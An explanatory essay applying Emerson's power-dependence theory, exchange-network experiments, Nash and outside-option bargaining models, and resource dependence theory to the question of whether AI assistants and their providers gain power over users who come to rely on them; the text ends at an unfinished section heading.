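# Power-dependence theory and AI assistants that become indispensable

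## Power as the other party's dependence

Power-dependence theory is a sociological account of where one party's power over another comes from. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) expressed its core as an equation in which the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. A bank has much power over a builder who needs a loan and can find no other lender, but very little over a builder with offers from several banks. Sociologists have since used the idea to study families, dating couples, workplaces and exchange networks. In 1978 Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied the same reasoning to organizations, where it is called resource dependence theory.

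The theory raises the question of whether an AI assistant rewarded for giving people control ends up with control over them because they can no longer do without it. Suppose a company trains an assistant to increase what people can do, and the training works. People hand more and more of their work to it and get more done, and after a while they could not easily go back. This is a success by the measure the company trained on, but by Emerson's equation, the people's new reliance is also power that somebody holds over them.

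Researchers have started to build assistants along these lines. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to help programmers by writing the predictable parts of their code and stopping where a real choice comes up. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong rival 78% of the time. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) go further, though only in theory, by proposing an AI agent whose only reward is a measure of how many different goals the people around it can reach. Both build on empowerment, a formal measure, usually in bits, of how much a person's actions can determine what happens.

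### The assistant, its provider and the reward

Three terms need explaining before the theory can say anything about this case, and "reward" is the one that misleads people most.

An AI model is a large network of connections whose strengths, the weights, come out of training on huge amounts of text and other data. After this general training, developers usually refine the model with reinforcement learning. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains it, they give the model positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. The feedback is the reward. It works as a score, and nobody hands anything over: the training procedure adjusts the weights so that outputs of the high-scoring kind become more likely. The score may come from people's ratings, or from an automatic check that a piece of code runs. In the case at issue here it comes from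 an estimate of how much the person can now do. (Ellis and colleagues, strictly speaking, skip the score. They pick out the right stretches of existing programs and train the model to reproduce them, which pushes it toward the same goal by another route.)

Training of this kind strengthens whatever raises the score. If people's reliance on the assistant raises the score, training can produce that reliance even if no one planned it and the model has no aims concerning power.

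A model becomes a product when a company combines it with other software. ChatGPT, for instance, puts several models behind a chat interface and connects them to the Web. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on the user's behalf, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. The phrase "on the user's behalf" is important because a search engine returns a list and leaves the person to act on it, whereas an assistant may book a flight, write to a landlord or change code, and may keep a memory of having done so.

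An assistant's provider is the company that runs it and decides its price, behavior and availability. The European Union's AI Act, in a passage reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, defines a provider somewhat more widely, as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Including free systems fits the theory well, since people can depend heavily on something that costs them nothing. A user may also rely on more than one company. When a shop's customer service chatbot runs on another firm's AI system, the customer relies on both companies and has probably heard of only one.

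### Power over whom?

Emerson argued that power is a property of the relation between two parties. To say that X has power is "vacant", he wrote, until one specifies over whom. He was criticizing other sociologists for treating power as an attribute of a person. They would ask who the influential people in a town were, rank them, and call the ranking the town's power structure. He objected that one person commonly dominates a second while deferring to a third. The pattern may even be circular, with X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which no ranking can represent.

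Emerson concluded that personal traits, skills and possessions have no place in the general theory, because something that gives power in one relation may give none in another. Wealth, for example, gives power over a person who needs money but much less over a monk.

Defining power as the other party's dependence is useful when discussing AI, because people often call a system "powerful" when they mean that it is capable. On Emerson's account, a program does not have power over anybody just because it can prove theorems that no mathematician can. It (or its provider) would gain some once a mathematician needed the proofs and had no other way of getting them. Even a mediocre assistant could give its provider considerable power over someone who has nothing better.

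Emerson calls the parties to a relation "actors", and an actor can be a person or a group, so a company qualifies. It is much less clear whether software can be an actor in his sense, so for most of what follows it is safer to treat the provider as the other party.

### Value and alternatives

In Emerson's account, A depends on B if A has goals that appropriate actions by B would help achieve. A's dependence increases with A's "motivational investment" in those goals, meaning how much A values them, and decreases with how available they are to A outside the relation with B.

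Emerson defines both parts broadly. His "goals" include gratifications people consciously seek and rewards they get from the relation without noticing, so a person can be dependent without knowing it. On availability, he mainly mentions other social relations, but he refers to alternative avenues in general, which surely include doing the thing oneself. For users of AI assistants, that may well be the main alternative. He also insists on counting the costs of the alternatives. An employee who could find another job nearby depends less on the current employer than one whose only other offer is a two-hour drive away.

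Value and availability closely resemble demand and supply, as Emerson acknowledged. He preferred the term "dependence" because it applies more widely. It describes the builder who wants capital, a child who wants a playmate, and a nation that wants its neighbors to respect a treaty, cases that differ only in motive.

Suppose an assistant's help is worth 10 to a user, on some scale of how well things go for the user. The best alternative, perhaps a rival product or the user's own unaided work, is worth 7 after subtracting the money and effort it takes. The user's dependence is the difference, 3. If the rival shuts down, or the user stops practicing and loses the skill, the best alternative might be worth only 2. Dependence then rises to 8, although the assistant's help is still worth 10. Someone who checked only the quality of the assistant's answers would not notice the change.

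Dependence can also fall as the help improves. If the help improves from 10 to 13 while the best alternative improves from 7 to 12, the user is better off and dependence drops from 3 to 1. Better help increases dependence only if it improves by more than the best alternative does.

The subtraction is an illustration, and Emerson did not commit himself to it. He writes that dependence is "directly proportional" to investment and "inversely proportional" to availability, which sounds like a fraction, but just before this he calls the precise form of the joint function "an empirical question" and claims only to give the directions. For the user above, division also gives greater dependence when the best alternative is worth 2 (10/2 is 5) than when it is worth 7 (10/7 is about 1.4). But the two formulas can rank other cases differently. Suppose help with a smaller task is worth 4 and the best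 alternative is worth 2. By subtraction, the user depends on the assistant less for this task (2) than for the original one (3), while by division the user depends on it more (2 against 1.4). The theory is therefore fairly reliable for predicting which way dependence moves when a single thing changes, but it is a poor guide to whether one relation involves more dependence than another until somebody settles the formula by measurement.

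John Thibaut and Harold Kelley had already built a psychology of relationships around alternatives in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959), and Emerson credits them with a similar emphasis on the link between power and dependence. They held that people judge a relationship against two standards. Whether people are satisfied depends on their general comparison level, which is roughly what they have come to expect. Whether they stay depends partly on their comparison level for alternatives, which is what they could get elsewhere. Schaefer and Kornienko's *Comparison processes in social exchange networks* calls these comparisons fundamental to exchange theories of power and observes that research has looked almost exclusively at the one about alternatives.

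Because of this distinction, satisfaction ratings can be a poor measure of dependence. Suppose one user expected help worth 5 and gets 10, while a rival offers 9. That user will be delighted with the product but hardly dependent on it. Another user expected 12 and gets 10, and is dissatisfied but stays because the next best option is worth 2. The second user is far more dependent but would give the lower satisfaction rating.

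### Power as potential

Emerson defines the power of A over B as the amount of resistance from B that A can potentially overcome. This power shows only when A makes a demand that goes against what B wants. He argues that it still exists between such demands, as a possibility that the parties may explore, test and occasionally use.

With both halves defined, the theory's premise takes its compact form:

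P(ab) = D(ba)

P(ba) = D(ab)

In the first line, the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. The second line exchanges the parties, because dependence normally runs both ways. Emerson defines power by resistance and dependence by value and alternatives, so the equation is a claim that two different things go together. It isn't true by definition and could turn out to be false.

The earlier example shows one reason the provider's power and the user's dependence would go together. The help is worth 10 to the user, and the best alternative is worth 7. Suppose the provider adds a demand, such as a higher price or permission to use private messages for advertising, that lowers the help's value to the user by c. The user gets 10 − c by complying and 7 by leaving, so a user who simply takes the better option will comply as long as c is below 3. If the alternative is worth only 2, the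 same user will comply as long as c is below 8. In each case, the largest demand the provider can impose equals the user's dependence, as the equation requires.

This derivation also shows that the equation assumes a user who can compare the options with some accuracy and is willing to leave, and a provider who can make the help conditional on compliance. Emerson builds the assumption about the provider into his starting point, where he says that mutual dependence puts each party in a position, "to some degree, to grant or deny" what the other wants. A supplier who cannot deny the other side something cannot use it to make demands, however badly the other side needs it.

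Emerson also refuses to restrict power to the domain in which the dependence arose. If A depends on B for love and respect, he writes, B might draw A into criminal activity that A would normally resist. By the same logic, someone who depends on an assistant to write code may face demands about data, money or which opinions the assistant shows its users. Norms and laws limit such demands in practice, but Emerson wanted to derive those limits from the theory, so he could not assume them at the outset.

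Good behavior also does not refute a claim of power. An assistant may serve its users faultlessly for years while its provider gains power over them but has yet to make a demand. The claim can still be tested. Emerson holds that any operational definition of power must refer to a change in B's conduct that is attributable to A's demands, so measuring the provider's power requires making a demand and observing the response, or finding a case in which someone has already made one.

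*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025), one of the more direct applications of Emerson to AI assistants, relies on this idea of latent power. An assistant can store, search and combine all its conversations with a user, while the user forgets most of what was said within weeks. Dorri and Zwick argue that this gives the party with the better record, usually the firm behind the assistant, a structural advantage whether or not it exploits it. Even a benevolent assistant that respects privacy would be part of the imbalance. In one of their scenarios, a user contests a decision, such as a refused loan, and the provider cites archived conversations as evidence, while the user has no comparable record to cite.

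Dorri and Zwick's paper is conceptual. It offers propositions for others to test but no data, so it does not establish how large such effects are. It does describe a realistic way for the user's best alternative to fall from 7 to 2. The paper considers only relationships in which the person cannot reconstruct the full history without the assistant's help. Even an equally good rival assistant would have to start without that history. Every month of use adds to what the user would lose by switching, and this can happen even if the quality of the current assistant's answers does not change.

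Emerson expected readers to object that he had described only one kind of power. In John French and Bertram Raven's 1959 list of the bases of power, "reward power", the ability to give people what they want, was just one item. He replied that his notion of dependence was general enough to cover most of the list, if not all of it. Later work suggests that this was a bit optimistic, at least as a description of what exchange theorists went on to study. According to *Social Exchange Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on the tradition, they studied the control of benefits almost exclusively until Linda Molm's ten-year research program on coercion, where one party can harm the other. This limitation is probably not serious for an assistant that has become indispensable, because the worry there is that someone will withdraw a benefit, which is the case Emerson's equation was made for.

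### Balanced power is still power

Since the equations come in a pair, each party to a relation has some power over the other. Emerson calls P(ab) minus P(ba) A's power advantage. If it is zero, the relation is balanced.

Emerson argues that power still operates in a balanced relation, where each party has equal power over the other. He compares two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, the Chicago students who committed a notorious murder together in 1924. Both relations may be perfectly balanced, but each murderer had a profound hold over the other, while neither casual friend could get the other to do much. Emerson suggests that in a case like Leopold and Loeb's, it might even make sense to say that the relation itself controls both parties. He captures the difference by defining the cohesion of a relation as the average of D(ab) and D(ba), though he allows that others might refine this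 definition. Later writers usually speak of mutual dependence instead.

The table gives invented numbers for four relations. In the first two, B is the user described earlier and A is the provider, which would lose a little, say 1, if this user left.

| Relation | Dependence of B on A | Dependence of A on B | Power advantage of A | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and provider, alternative worth 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
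| User and provider, alternative worth 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Two casual friends | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two inseparable friends | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The first and third rows have the same cohesion, but only one of them is balanced. The second row has more cohesion than the first only because the user has lost the means to leave the provider. The technical meaning of "cohesion" can therefore differ greatly from the everyday one.

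The idea that the less dependent party sets the terms was also familiar before 1962. Willard Waller, who studied dating among American college students in the 1930s, stated it in 1938 as the principle of least interest: whichever partner cares less about keeping the relationship going can dictate its conditions. Emerson's first example of an unbalanced relation is also a courtship. A girl wants desperately to date, and a young man takes her out occasionally while seeing others. When he discovers his advantage and presses it, she can keep the dates only by giving up something else she values. Emerson goes further than Waller by dividing "interest" into how much each person values the relationship and what alternatives each has. The young man may like her company a great deal and still have the advantage, because he has other girls to ask and she has no one else to go out with.

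There is some evidence for Waller's version. *The principle of least interest* (2006) followed dating couples for several years and repeatedly asked both partners which of them, if either, was more emotionally involved. The less involved partners felt they had more control over whether the relationship continued. This is only their perception of control over one matter, so it does not show that they could overcome resistance on others. Couples with equal involvement were more satisfied and more likely to stay together, as Emerson would have expected, since he thought unbalanced relations unstable. But the perceived inequalities tended to persist over the years, so any pressure toward balance did not work quickly.

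### The two children and the newcomer

In Emerson's best-known illustration, nobody has to notice an advantage and decide to use it, as the young man did. Two children, A and B, live near each other and have no other playmates. They enjoy playing together equally and contribute equally to the play. Their relation is balanced, and they might arrive at egalitarian rules such as taking turns.

Then a third child, C, moves into the neighborhood and gets to know A but not B, so A has someone else to play with. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, and he says that none of the children need to understand what is happening. On afternoons when A is with C, B has nobody to play with and begins to feel the dependence more. B then agrees more readily when A proposes a game. Because B agrees more often, A proposes more games and becomes more aware of being the one who decides. In time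 both children come to see themselves in these roles, which keeps the pattern going.

Suppose each child's dependence on the other starts at 6. When C arrives, A's dependence on B falls to, say, 2, but B's dependence on A stays at 6 because B's own situation has not changed. The equations therefore give A the same power over B as before. A's advantage of 4 comes entirely from the drop in B's power over A, from 6 to 2. A could always make B's afternoons miserable, but before C came along, B could do the same to A, and this had kept the rules fair.

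Emerson concludes that what goes on inside one relation is a function of the whole network around it. He extends the example to a case where many builders depend on one loan agent and have no other lender. This is a monopoly, in which the builders are connected only through the agent.

A provider with many users is in roughly the same position as the loan agent, or would be if its users had nowhere else to go. While an assistant is new and has a few hundred users, losing any one of them hurts the provider, and it answers complaints. As more people sign up, the provider's dependence on each early user falls close to zero. Its power advantage over that user therefore grows, even if the user gets the same help and relies on it no more than before. If the user's alternatives also decline, the user becomes more dependent on the provider and the advantage grows further.

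This doesn't require bad intentions from the company or the software, just as it didn't with the children. But Emerson did not think such a state was final. He thought that having an advantage encourages a party to use it, which pushes the weaker party either to make the demands less painful to meet or to change the values and alternatives that made it dependent.

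## Tests of the theory in experiments and bargaining models

In Emerson's story of the newcomer, the child who gains a second playmate differs from the other child only in who else is around to play with. From the 1970s onward, sociologists reproduced that difference many times in the laboratory. They had volunteers who were strangers divide points, controlled who could deal with whom, and compared how many points each person got.

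An exchange network has at least three people, each of whom can trade with at least one other but usually not with everyone. Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016), in *Social Exchange Networks*, review experiments on these networks and trace the standard design to a 1983 study by Karen Cook, Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi. The experimenters assign people to positions at random and keep them there. In each round, connected pairs bargain over a fixed number of points by sending offers and counteroffers. If they agree before time runs out, each takes the agreed share, and if they don't, both get nothing. Because the assignment is random, negotiating skill is a poor explanation for any lasting difference between positions.

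### How exclusion creates dependence

Most of these experiments also allow each person only one trade per round. Suppose B and C can each trade with A but not with each other, and every trade divides 20 points. In the first round A and B split evenly, and C gets nothing. C would rather have 8 points than none, so in the next round C offers A 12. A accepts and B gets nothing, so B then offers A 14. A only has to take the better offer each time, without demanding anything or knowing that B and C are competing. Nothing obvious stops the bidding until A gets nearly all 20 points.

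If A can trade with both B and C in the same round, A's trade with C no longer prevents a trade with B. If B refuses a fair split, A cannot make up the loss by trading with C, because A would have made that trade anyway. A still earns more than B in total, but has no particular power over B. Emerson called the first kind of network negatively connected and the second positively connected. As Neuhofer and colleagues point out, the experiments mostly concern negatively connected networks, so they are less informative about a supplier that can serve everybody at once, as a software company more or less can.

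The story about A, B and C also assumes that people who are consistently included in exchanges ask for more, and people who are consistently excluded ask for less. Skvoretz and Zhang (1997), in *Actors' responses to outcomes in exchange networks*, identify this as the assumption behind the leading theories. It requires very little strategic thinking.

The number of partners a person has can be a misleading guide to their power. Suppose five people, V, W, X, Y and Z, stand in a line and can trade only with their immediate neighbors. At most two trades can take place per round, so somebody always misses out. The possible pairs of trades are VW with XY, VW with YZ, and WX with YZ. W and Y appear in all three, so when two trades happen, the person who misses out is V, X or Z. X has as many partners as W or Y, but each of X's partners can trade instead with someone who has no other partner.

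In 1983, Cook and her colleagues used a five-person network to separate power from centrality in this way, and the people in positions like those of W and Y did better than the person in the middle. The researchers let subjects see only whom they might deal with and what they themselves earned, not the whole network or other people's profits. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, this was meant to limit the influence of people's preferences for equal shares. The advantage still emerged, which supports Emerson's claim that neither party has to understand the situation.

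### Value, coalitions and the exact split

In an earlier experiment, Cook and Emerson (1978) varied the value of the trades but gave everyone the same number of possible partners. In the balanced network all trades were worth the same, while in the unbalanced one a trade with the central person was worth more than a trade between two others.

In an invented example, four people can all trade with one another. A trade with A divides 20 points, and any other trade divides 8. B, C and D can get about 4 each by trading among themselves, so none of them will accept less than 4 from A. But each will accept 4 if the other two are willing to, which leaves A with 16. Cook and Emerson's results fit this reasoning. The gap between the central person's profits and everyone else's shrank to a very low level in the balanced network and persisted in the unbalanced one.

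Researchers then mostly studied the shape of networks rather than value until the late 1990s. Molm and colleagues returned to value in *The value of exchange* and found that the value of a person's alternatives affected power about as strongly as their availability did, whether alternative partners were plentiful or scarce. Emerson defined dependence by both value and availability, so this finding supports his definition fairly directly.

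Cook and Gillmore showed in 1984 how much advantage a person can gain by playing others off against each other. They let the two weak members of a three-person network form a coalition against the strong one. The weak members did so more often when the power imbalance was greater, and the coalition and the strong member then split the profits almost equally.

Predicting the exact split has been harder. Cook and Yamagishi proposed in 1992 that two people settle where they are equally dependent on each other. If they divide S points, A's best alternative is worth a, and B's is worth b, then A's share x satisfies

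x − a = (S − x) − b

so that x = (S + a − b)/2. With 20 points and no alternatives, each gets 10. If A could get 8 elsewhere and B nothing, A gets 14.

Yamagishi and Cook found in an experiment the following year that people in strong positions did gain more, as this theory predicts. But when Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008, the theory ranked ninth. The top-ranked theory combined a measure of each position's power in the network with an estimate of how much its occupant would resist a poor offer. Willer had helped to develop that theory, and a second comparison that also favored it reused the 2008 data, which is reason for some caution about the exact ranking. Still, the rival theories largely agree that position produces an advantage and disagree mainly about its size.

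### Power without intent

People bargain openly in these experiments, but Linda Molm studied exchange without negotiation. Her subjects chose whether to benefit a partner without knowing what they would get back, and they could also punish one another.

Emerson assumed that people who have a power advantage will use it. Molm (1997) found in *The structural determination of power use* that this holds for the power to reward but not for the power to punish. It holds for reward power because people can use that power by accident. Suppose B does A a favor in each of ten rounds, while A divides ten favors equally between B and C. B has given ten favors and received five. A has not threatened B or tried to get a good deal, and may think of this as being fair to two friends. Molm explains in *Dependence and risk* that this use of power is a by-product of seeking exchange with other partners.

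Punishment has no such by-product, so to gain from it a person has to notice that a partner has failed to deliver and penalize the failure consistently enough that the partner sees the connection. Even those of Molm's subjects with a strong incentive to coerce punished very rarely, and their use of punishment declined before it could change the partner's behavior. She attributes this to the risk of retaliation and the fear of losing what the partner already gave, and in *The effects of coercion* she adds norms of fairness. The people with most to gain from coercion were those getting the fewest rewards, but they also depended heavily on their partners, so they were in a poor position to provoke a conflict.

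Punishment had weak effects largely because people left the power unused. When Molm created a structural advantage that induced people to use either reward power or punishment power, the two had equal effects on the distribution of exchange. When she removed the risk of retaliation, people used coercion more and it became more effective. A long record of restraint is therefore poor evidence that someone has no power to harm.

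Molm's distinction helps in judging the AI case. If a provider moves its best engineers to more lucrative customers, its other users may get a worse product even though the provider has demanded nothing of them. This would resemble the accidental use of reward power. By contrast, threatening to cut off a particular user would be a deliberate strategy.

### Fairness and commitment

The form of an exchange affects how much power people use and how they feel about each other. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* (Molm, Peterson and Takahashi, 1999) compared bargaining over binding agreements with reciprocal exchanges, in which people give separately and hope for a return. Average power use was lower in reciprocal exchanges, although the results only partly supported the paper's specific predictions. *Risk and trust in social exchange* (Molm, Takahashi and Peterson, 2000) found that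 trust and affection also grew more strongly in reciprocal exchanges.

People's sense of fairness depended on more than what they received. In experiments that Molm and her colleagues published in 2003, people who bargained held their partners more responsible for an outcome than people who exchanged favors did, even when the outcomes were the same. Among people who exchanged favors, how often the partner reciprocated affected judgments of fairness, but the value of what the partner gave did not. A relation with frequent small benefits could therefore seem fair even if one side gained much more. The same may be true of relations with a helpful AI assistant, though these experiments did not involve one.

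A shared identity can restrain the stronger party. In *Network structure and emotion in exchange relations* (1998), Lawler and Yoon gave a whole network a common group identity and found that people in central positions exploited those at the edges less.

Commitment can reduce a power advantage or help to preserve it, depending on who commits. Lawler and Yoon's *Commitment in exchange relations* reports three experiments in which repeated successful exchange led people to stay with a partner despite attractive alternatives, and to give each other small gifts. If A stays with B and ignores C, A gives up the alternative that gave A its advantage. But if B stays loyal and ignores other offers, B remains open to A's demands as long as the loyalty lasts.

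Affection may also not help between partners of unequal power, where it would be most useful. In the 1998 experiment, positive feelings from successful exchange built cohesion between equal partners but not between unequal ones.

### What bargaining theory adds

Economists approach the same problem through bargaining. John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers will choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. If they divide S, with fallbacks a and b, this means choosing shares x and y to maximize

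(x − a)(y − b), where x + y = S.

The two gains have a fixed sum, S − a − b, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so x − a = y − b. Cook and Yamagishi reached the same rule by equalizing dependence, if one measures dependence by subtraction.

The user in the previous section values an assistant's help at 10. Suppose serving this user costs the provider nothing extra and the two bargain over the price. If neither has an alternative, the price is 5 and the user keeps a benefit of 5. If the user has an alternative worth 2, they have only 8 points of gain to share, so the price falls to 4 and the user keeps 6. With an alternative worth 7, the price is 1.5 and the user keeps 8.5. A better alternative always improves the user's deal, even though the user never takes it.

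In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) thought economists had been naive in treating outside options this way. The user with an alternative worth 2 would get 5 from an even split, so a threat to leave and take 2 is not believable. The provider can ignore it and keep the price at 5. Under the outside-option principle, the alternative affects the deal only if it is worth more than 5, because only then would the user leave. If it is worth 7, the provider has to let the user keep 7 and can charge 3.

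| Worth of the user's alternative | User's dependence (highest acceptable price) | Price by Nash's rule | Price by the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Binmore and colleagues' experiment found that the strategic prediction performed well compared with the conventional one. This counts against the expectation that each increase in dependence produces a worse deal. In the last column, the price rises as the user's alternative declines from 7 to 5, but it rises no further even if the user loses the alternative entirely.

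The result doesn't refute Emerson's equation, which describes the resistance A could potentially overcome. The second column gives that limit, and the other two give predictions of how much of it A gets when both sides can bargain. A company that can set a non-negotiable price might get closer to the limit, although a single price for many users would have to suit people with very different alternatives. Whether a provider could credibly refuse service to someone who won't pay is a separate question.

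The outside-option principle also fits the network experiments better than it may seem to. When A can choose between B and C, whichever of them missed out last time is ready to offer A more than the current deal. A would take that offer, so A's threat to switch is believable. The principle makes a difference when the alternative is worse than the current deal.

An alternative that a person can use during a dispute has a different effect. Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky had argued in 1986 that income people receive while talks are stalled can affect the split, even if it is lower than what they would get from an agreement. Switching to a rival usually ends the talks, but a programmer can write code by hand for a week and then resume negotiations. If that work is worth 2 on the same scale, the programmer can hold out more comfortably, and the price should be closer to 4 than to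 5. People's own skills may therefore be worth more in bargaining than an equally good rival product, if they can still use them.

### Baldwin's objection

All these calculations put both parties' gains on a single scale, and the political scientist David Baldwin questioned whether that is legitimate. His *Power and Social Exchange* (1978) begins with Robert Dahl's idea that A has power over B when A gets B to do something B would not otherwise have done. By this standard, buying a loaf of bread is an exercise of power, since the customer's payment gets the shopkeeper to hand it over. Baldwin concludes that every exchange can be described in terms of power, and most power relations as exchanges.

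Baldwin treats robbery as an exchange. "Your money or your life" offers the victim a trade, and he remarks that a doctor might offer much the same one to a patient who needs an expensive operation. The difference depends partly on what people already expect to keep. A robbery is over too quickly for the victim to get used to the prospect of dying, whereas hostages sometimes come to expect death and thank their captors for sparing them. People's expectations of an assistant could shift in a similar way. A new user sees access as a benefit on offer, while someone who has relied on it for years may experience losing it as a punishment.

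Some power does not fit the exchange model. If A secretly turns up the heating and B takes off a sweater, A has influenced B without offering or threatening anything. Similarly, an assistant could influence its users by selecting what they read, and its power over them would not have to equal their dependence on it.

Baldwin mainly disputes the view that power is necessarily unequal. The sociologist Peter Blau had written that mutual influence of equal strength indicates a lack of power. Baldwin answers that the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other with nuclear weapons, and it would be odd to say that neither had any power over the other. He also doubts that anyone can establish which party has more power. If A can get B to play the piano and B can get A to rake the yard, the two can't be compared because social life has no common unit like money in commerce.

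Exchange theorists have a good reply to the first complaint. Baldwin argues against Blau and George Homans but does not cite Emerson, who held that balanced relations can contain a great deal of power. Exchange theorists can also point to Molm's later work, *Punishment and coercion*, which rejects the restriction of exchange theory to rewards. Baldwin had asked for a concept of exchange broad enough to include negative sanctions, and Molm supplied one that experimenters could test.

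The complaint about units is harder to answer. Emerson calculates power advantage by subtracting one party's dependence from the other's, which makes sense in a laboratory where both want points. But a user's dependence on an assistant may be work that would not get done without it, while the provider's dependence on the user is revenue. One could ask how much money each would give up to keep the relation going, but a hundred dollars means something very different to a student and to a large company. It is reasonable to say who has the advantage when one party would lose a livelihood and the other would barely notice, but much less safe to put a number on it.

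### When dependence leads to unequal outcomes

The experiments give good support to the limited prediction that when people deal with each other repeatedly, someone who has better alternatives that are worth taking tends to end up with more. Fairness and commitment can reduce the difference, and neither Emerson's account nor its rivals reliably predict its exact size.

Coercion requires intent, but a stronger party can gain from its power unintentionally by accepting better offers or spending more time with other partners. This explanation fits less well when a provider can serve all its users at once, because they don't have to outbid one another for a place. But the provider could still take advantage of their dependence without anyone planning to. If it tested different prices and kept whichever brought in the most revenue, it would tend to charge more to users with poor alternatives,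 even if nobody at the company had asked why they were willing to pay.

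## Dependence on suppliers and on subordinates in organizations

Researchers have also applied Emerson's reasoning to organizations, where dependence can have more serious consequences than in the exchange experiments, whose subjects had little more than points at stake. A factory may have to shut if a supplier stops delivering, and a manager may be helpless for a week when the only person who understands the ordering system is ill. The manager's dependence is probably the closest human parallel to relying on an AI assistant, since secretaries and technicians also work on other people's behalf and have no formal authority over them.

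### Three tests of a supplier's power

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) argue in *The External Control of Organizations* that an organization survives only as long as outsiders keep providing it with money, materials, staff and acceptance. The outsiders can therefore ask for things in return. They can ask for more when the resource is more important to the organization, when they have more discretion over it, and when it has fewer other sources.

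An organization can depend heavily on a supplier it pays little. A resource's importance depends partly on what Pfeffer and Salancik call criticality, which *Resource Dependence Theory* (Nienhüser, 2008) explains as the organization's ability to keep functioning without the resource. For example, yeast might make up 1% of a bakery's costs and flour 30%, but without yeast the bakery would have no bread to sell the next day.

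Discretion is a supplier's ability to decide who gets the resource and to withhold it. The wholesaler normally has this ability because it owns the yeast, but a one-year contract at a fixed price would remove most of it until renewal. People can also have discretion over things they do not own. If the delivery van is half empty one morning, the driver may decide which shops go short.

Sources are concentrated when only a few suppliers control them. If seven wholesalers deliver to a bakery's street, the bakery can ignore an unreasonable demand from any one of them. But if all seven buy from a single manufacturer, that manufacturer has power over the bakery that none of the wholesalers has.

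Pfeffer and Salancik define dependence as the product of a resource's importance and the concentration of control over it, so dependence requires both. A bakery that doesn't use gold leaf does not depend on the only shop in town that sells it. The bakery does need yeast, but if seven wholesalers compete to supply it, the bakery does not depend much on any one of them.

The test of discretion is the most useful addition, because Emerson took discretion for granted. The bakery needs water and has only one source of it, so the local water company easily meets the other two conditions. But if the law requires the company to serve everybody at published prices, the company can't use the water to get anything else out of the baker. An AI provider that had to keep serving its users on fixed terms would be in much the same position.

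Pfeffer and Salancik also tested whether dependent organizations comply with demands. In one study, Israeli managers said how much of their return they would give up to invest in a government-created development area. Managers whose firms sold a larger share of their output to the government were willing to give up more. In another study, American defense contractors that depended more on government business gave more positive replies to women seeking jobs, at a time when the law required contractors to take affirmative action.

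These studies come closer to Emerson's definition of power than most of the evidence on organizations, because each involves a demand and a response. They are not conclusive, because the managers' sacrifice was hypothetical and the fear of losing sales may not have been the only pressure on companies. A government that buys from companies can also regulate and fine them.

Nienhüser finds further support in research on farm equipment dealers. Dealers who thought they depended more on their main supplier also thought it had more influence over them, although this may only show that the same people gave similar answers to two similar questions. Stronger evidence comes from a 1989 finding that dealers behaved less opportunistically toward a supplier the more they depended on it.

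### Power imbalance and mutual dependence

Suppliers usually need their customers too. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, give the example of Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. General Motors could not get car bodies in such volume anywhere else, but it was also Fisher's main customer.

Resource dependence theory offered an explanation of why companies like these merge. A firm that owns its supplier no longer has to bargain with it, so Pfeffer and Salancik expected companies to absorb the organizations they depended on, even when this didn't increase profit or efficiency. Early studies gave this some support, finding that mergers between industries were more common when the industries traded heavily with each other.

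Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) objected that the theory had combined two different things, power imbalance and mutual dependence, in its concept of interdependence. Power imbalance is Emerson's power advantage, and mutual dependence is his cohesion, measured as a total rather than an average.

Casciaro and Piskorski argued that mutual dependence and power imbalance have opposite effects on mergers. In their study of mergers and acquisitions between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000, mutual dependence was a key driver of mergers and power imbalance was an obstacle. As Davis and Cobb summarize the explanation, the stronger firm doesn't want to give up the advantages of its position. A weak firm has good reason to want a merger with a supplier that exploits its dependence, but the supplier profits from that dependence and has little reason to agree. When both firms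 are vulnerable to each other, both can gain from merging.

Combining mutual dependence and power imbalance into a single concept of interdependence can hide their separate effects on mergers. Suppose firm A's dependence on B is 3 and B's dependence on A is 8, so mutual dependence is 11 and the imbalance is 5. If A's dependence rises to 4, mutual dependence rises to 12 and the imbalance falls to 4. On Casciaro and Piskorski's account, both changes make a merger more likely. If B's dependence rises to 9 instead, mutual dependence again rises to 12, but the imbalance rises to 6, and the two changes have opposite effects on the likelihood of a merger. A researcher who recorded only that the firms had become more interdependent could therefore find more mergers, fewer mergers or no change.

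The everyday remark that two parties have "come to depend on each other more" is ambiguous in the same way, since it leaves open whether one has gained power over the other.

In *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, Drees and Heugens later combined the results of 147 studies of mergers and less drastic arrangements, such as alliances, joint ventures and directors who sit on the boards of two companies. Organizations with greater resource dependence formed more of these arrangements, as the theory predicts, but the effects were small. The average correlation ranged from .08 for alliances to .17 for shared directors. Squaring the larger figure shows that resource dependence and shared directors have only about 3% of their variation in common. Drees and Heugens point out that other leading theories of organizations do about equally well.

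They also separated power imbalance from mutual dependence and found the same average correlation, .10, for both. Casciaro and Piskorski had found opposite effects, but the results may be compatible. The average covers all the arrangements taken together, and a strong firm that would refuse to merge with a weak one might still be glad to form an alliance with it. Imbalance is probably an obstacle to mergers in particular and doesn't generally stop organizations from forming ties with each other.

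### How far to trust the evidence on companies

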